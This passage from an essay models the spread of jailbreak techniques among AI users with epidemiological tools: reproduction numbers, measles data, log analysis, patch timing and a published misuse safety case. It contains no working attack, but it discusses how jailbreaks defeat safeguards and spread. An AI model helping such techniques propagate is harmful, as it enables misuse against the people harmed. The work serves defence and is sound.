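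They also derived how much reducing introductions helps. When the local R is below 1, local infections are proportional to the number of introductions multiplied by 1/(1 − R), so 90 per cent fewer introductions means 90 per cent fewer infections. When R is above 1, their equations give nearly the same final size for any number of introductions above zero. Reducing introductions then helps only if so few remain that all their chains might die out by chance. For a jailbreak with an R of 1.5 and a k of 0.1, cutting introductions from 1,000 to 100 would still leave take-off more than 99.9 per cent likely (own calculation).

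### How many adopters it takes to measure R

Since the two cases are so different, a provider needs to know whether R is above or below 1. Uneven spreading makes this hard to tell. If R is 0.8 and k is 0.1, the variance in the number of offspring per adopter is R + R²/k, or 7.2. Counting the offspring of 100 adopters would then typically give a 95 per cent confidence interval for R of about 0.3 to 1.3. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 either way would take about 2,800 adopters, compared with about 300 if offspring followed a Poisson distribution (own calculation).

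Even a sample of 2,800 would leave values of R up to 0.9 plausible. At R = 0.9, the bound for A = 10,000 is 10 per cent, twice the bound at R = 0.8. The calculation also treats the sampling error as a symmetrical bell curve, which makes small samples look more reliable than they are. A typical sample of 100 contains too few of the rare heavy spreaders, so estimates of R from samples of that size are more often too low than too high.

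Lloyd-Smith (2007), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter*, used simulated outbreaks to test how well researchers can estimate k. Samples of 100 or more gave accurate estimates when k was 1 or less, while samples of 10 were unreliable. Small samples tended to make spreading look more even than it was.

Some gaps in the data cause errors that a larger sample doesn't remove. Health authorities may overlook people who infect nobody, because no cluster of cases draws attention to them. Lloyd-Smith found that this makes the estimate of k too high. It also raises the estimate of R. With an R of 0.8 and a k of 0.1, about 80 per cent of adopters recruit nobody, and missing half of them would raise the estimate of R to about 1.3 (own calculation).

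Studying only outbreaks that grew also inflates estimates of R. In simulations with a true R of 0.5, the median estimate from such outbreaks was above 1, because a chain of 100 adopters contains at least 99 offspring whatever the technique's R. Measuring R from famous jailbreaks would introduce the same bias.

These errors make R look too high, so a bound based on the inflated estimate would be valid but probably useless. Missing some of each adopter's offspring is more dangerous because it makes R look too low. If a provider notices only half of the people each adopter recruits, an R of 1.6 will look like 0.8. The provider can't detect this error from the estimate of k, because Lloyd-Smith shows that random undercounting of this kind leaves k unchanged.

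### How epidemiologists deal with repeated introductions

Countries that have eliminated measles also have to separate introductions from local spread. Travellers keep bringing the virus in, and health officials want to know whether it would die out without them. If A imported cases lead to about A/(1 − R) cases in total, then R is about 1 minus the share of cases that were imported. Officials don't need to trace every infection to use this method, as long as they can recognise the imported cases.

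*Factors Associated With Measles Transmission in the United States* (Gastañaduy, Funk and colleagues, 2019) examined 2,218 cases from 2001 to 2017, of which 573 were imported. This implies an R of 0.74. But the cases formed 696 separate groups, 490 of them single cases, so at least 123 groups had no known imported case. If each of those began with an unnoticed importation, R was 0.69 (own calculation).

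Gastañaduy and colleagues estimated R from the timing of cases instead. The time between one person's symptoms and those of someone they infect averages about 11 days. For each patient, the researchers used the distribution of these gaps to estimate how likely each earlier patient in the group was to have infected them. They put R at 0.56 for people infected abroad and 0.67 for people infected in the United States. Applying this method to jailbreaks would require knowing how long adopters usually take to pass one on, but a post that stays online for years has no typical delay.

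Estimates of R can agree closely and still give very different bounds. *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* estimates R for 2014 to 2016 as 0.79 from the share of imported cases, 0.83 from the sizes of outbreaks and 0.76 from the number of generations. All three confidence intervals lie below 1, but their upper ends are 0.86, 0.97 and 0.90. At those values, each introduction leads to an average of 7, 33 or 10 cases, including the introduced case (own calculation).

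A Californian measles outbreak that began at the Disney theme parks resembles a jailbreak that starts with one popular post. According to *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak*, 40 initial cases led to 91 more, and R was about 0.69. The formula A/(1 − R) gives 129 cases, close to the actual 131. The match does not independently test the formula, because the estimate of R came from the same outbreak. With the national estimate of R for 2001 to 2011, 0.52, the formula gives only 83 cases (own calculation).

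R can also rise after researchers have measured it. The United States lost its measles-elimination status in November 2026 (PBS News, *U.S. and Mexico officially lose measles-elimination status*, 2026). Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026) attributes the decision to more than 12 months of continuous transmission and puts the year's cases at over 5,400. Twelve months is about 33 generations of measles. With an R of 0.74, the chance that a single introduction lasts that long is at most about one in 20,000 (own calculation), so R had almost certainly risen, at least in some communities, and a bound based on the figures for 2001 to 2017 would have been badly wrong.

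Officials had to decide whether the measles outbreaks formed one continuous chain or came from separate introductions. ProPublica analysed the genetic code of viruses from the outbreaks and concluded that officials could find it difficult to show that measles wasn't spreading continuously. For jailbreaks, the equivalent evidence is shared wording, which is weaker because two users with the same wording may both have copied it from the same web page.

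### What a provider's logs could show

A provider could search its logs for the first time each account used a technique, including copies and near-copies. The search would show how many accounts on its service adopted the technique, how fast that number grew, and how long the provider took to patch the technique. The logs would not show who told whom, so the provider would still have to work out how many adopters belonged in A.

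If the provider gets that split wrong, its forecasts may be wrong even though its totals look right. Suppose 50,000 people have adopted a technique, 10,000 of them from outside, so R is 0.8. If the provider wrongly treats half of the other 40,000 as independent discoverers, it will put A at 30,000 and R at 0.4. The formula still gives 50,000. But if a new post brings in another 10,000 people, the provider will expect about 17,000 extra adopters in total, when the true average is 50,000 (own calculation). A safer approach is to count people as coming from outside only if there is evidence for it, which raises the estimate of R.

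The bound depends on the time to patch, because A grows for as long as the technique works. If 1,000 people a week adopt the technique from outside and the provider takes ten weeks to patch it, A is 10,000 and the chance of reaching a million users is at most 5 per cent. Patching it in two weeks would lower A to 2,000 and the bound to 1 per cent. Patching it within a day would lower the bound to about 0.07 per cent, if no variant got round the patch (own calculation).

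*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes daily patching in its plan for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some limit. In this one, the developer adds newly found jailbreaks to its training data and updates the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice to afford.

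No provider can see the whole spread, because its logs don't cover other companies' services, open-weight models on people's own computers, or private groups where people exchange jailbreaks. Someone who learns a technique there and then tries it on the provider's model will look like a new introduction. If the provider only wants to limit adoption among its own users, it can count such people towards A. But A will then keep rising if the technique has an R above 1 elsewhere, even if the provider's users hardly share it.

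In the travel model of Arino and colleagues, cases in the exporting region gave the best warning. They simulated travel bans with an R of 1.5 in both places. Without a ban, an average of 49.4 per cent of the receiving community became infected. A ban triggered by the first case detected in that community began on day 73 on average and cut the figure to 13.3 per cent. A ban triggered by 11 local cases reduced infections by less than a fifth. A ban triggered by 60 detected cases in the exporting region was more effective than one triggered by the first local case.

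A provider may learn about a jailbreak earlier from forums and marketplaces than from its own logs. The hypothetical developer in the safety case has its testers search these sites for as long as the model is in use. Waiting for a reliable estimate of R would also delay a response. Arino and colleagues required at least 12 detected cases before estimating R, so even their most sensitive trigger based on it took an average of 34 days. Simple case counts could trigger a ban within the first few days.

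### From the number of users to harm

Even an exactly measured bound would limit only the number of users. For the most serious misuse, such as building a biological weapon, one capable user may be enough. Suppose one in a million people who adopt the technique is willing and able to cause a catastrophe with it. With an expected reach of 50,000, the chance that at least one such person adopts it is at most 5 per cent. The provider would have to keep the expected reach at or below 1,000 to lower that limit to 0.1 per cent (own calculation).

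Those figures are optimistic because they are based on treating dangerous people as a random sample of adopters. Someone planning an attack has a strong reason to search for a jailbreak and may find one while few others know about it. A jailbreak can therefore die out after three adopters and still do enormous harm if one of them is planning an attack.

Clymer and colleagues estimate expected harm without predicting spread. They multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage a success would cause. To test the worst case, they simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit, so a developer that can fix the problem or restrict access within one month would act in time.

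For severe misuse, this is a better basis for a decision than a bound on spread, because it needs no estimate of R. But the three-month figure comes from example settings, and in the model an attempt means more than two weeks of work by a novice. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the case is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, or when the harm comes quickly. They also assume that releasing a jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, although a well-publicised one might encourage more people to try.

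For everyday abuse, such as sexualised images or scam messages, harm grows roughly with the number of users, so limiting that number is useful. The provider can use the expected reach, A/(1 − R), without Markov's inequality. In one sample of Grok's output, the average was 2.4 images per user. If each adopter makes an average of 2.4 abusive images, A is 10,000 and R is 0.8, the expected total is at most 120,000 images. A few heavy users can produce much of the total, so the average has to include them, and it has to remain valid for later adopters.

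The provider can use the same formula to compare countermeasures. Taking posts down early enough to halve A would prevent half of those images, and so would lowering R from 0.8 to 0.6 (own calculation). The provider could then choose whichever was cheaper or blocked fewer innocent users.
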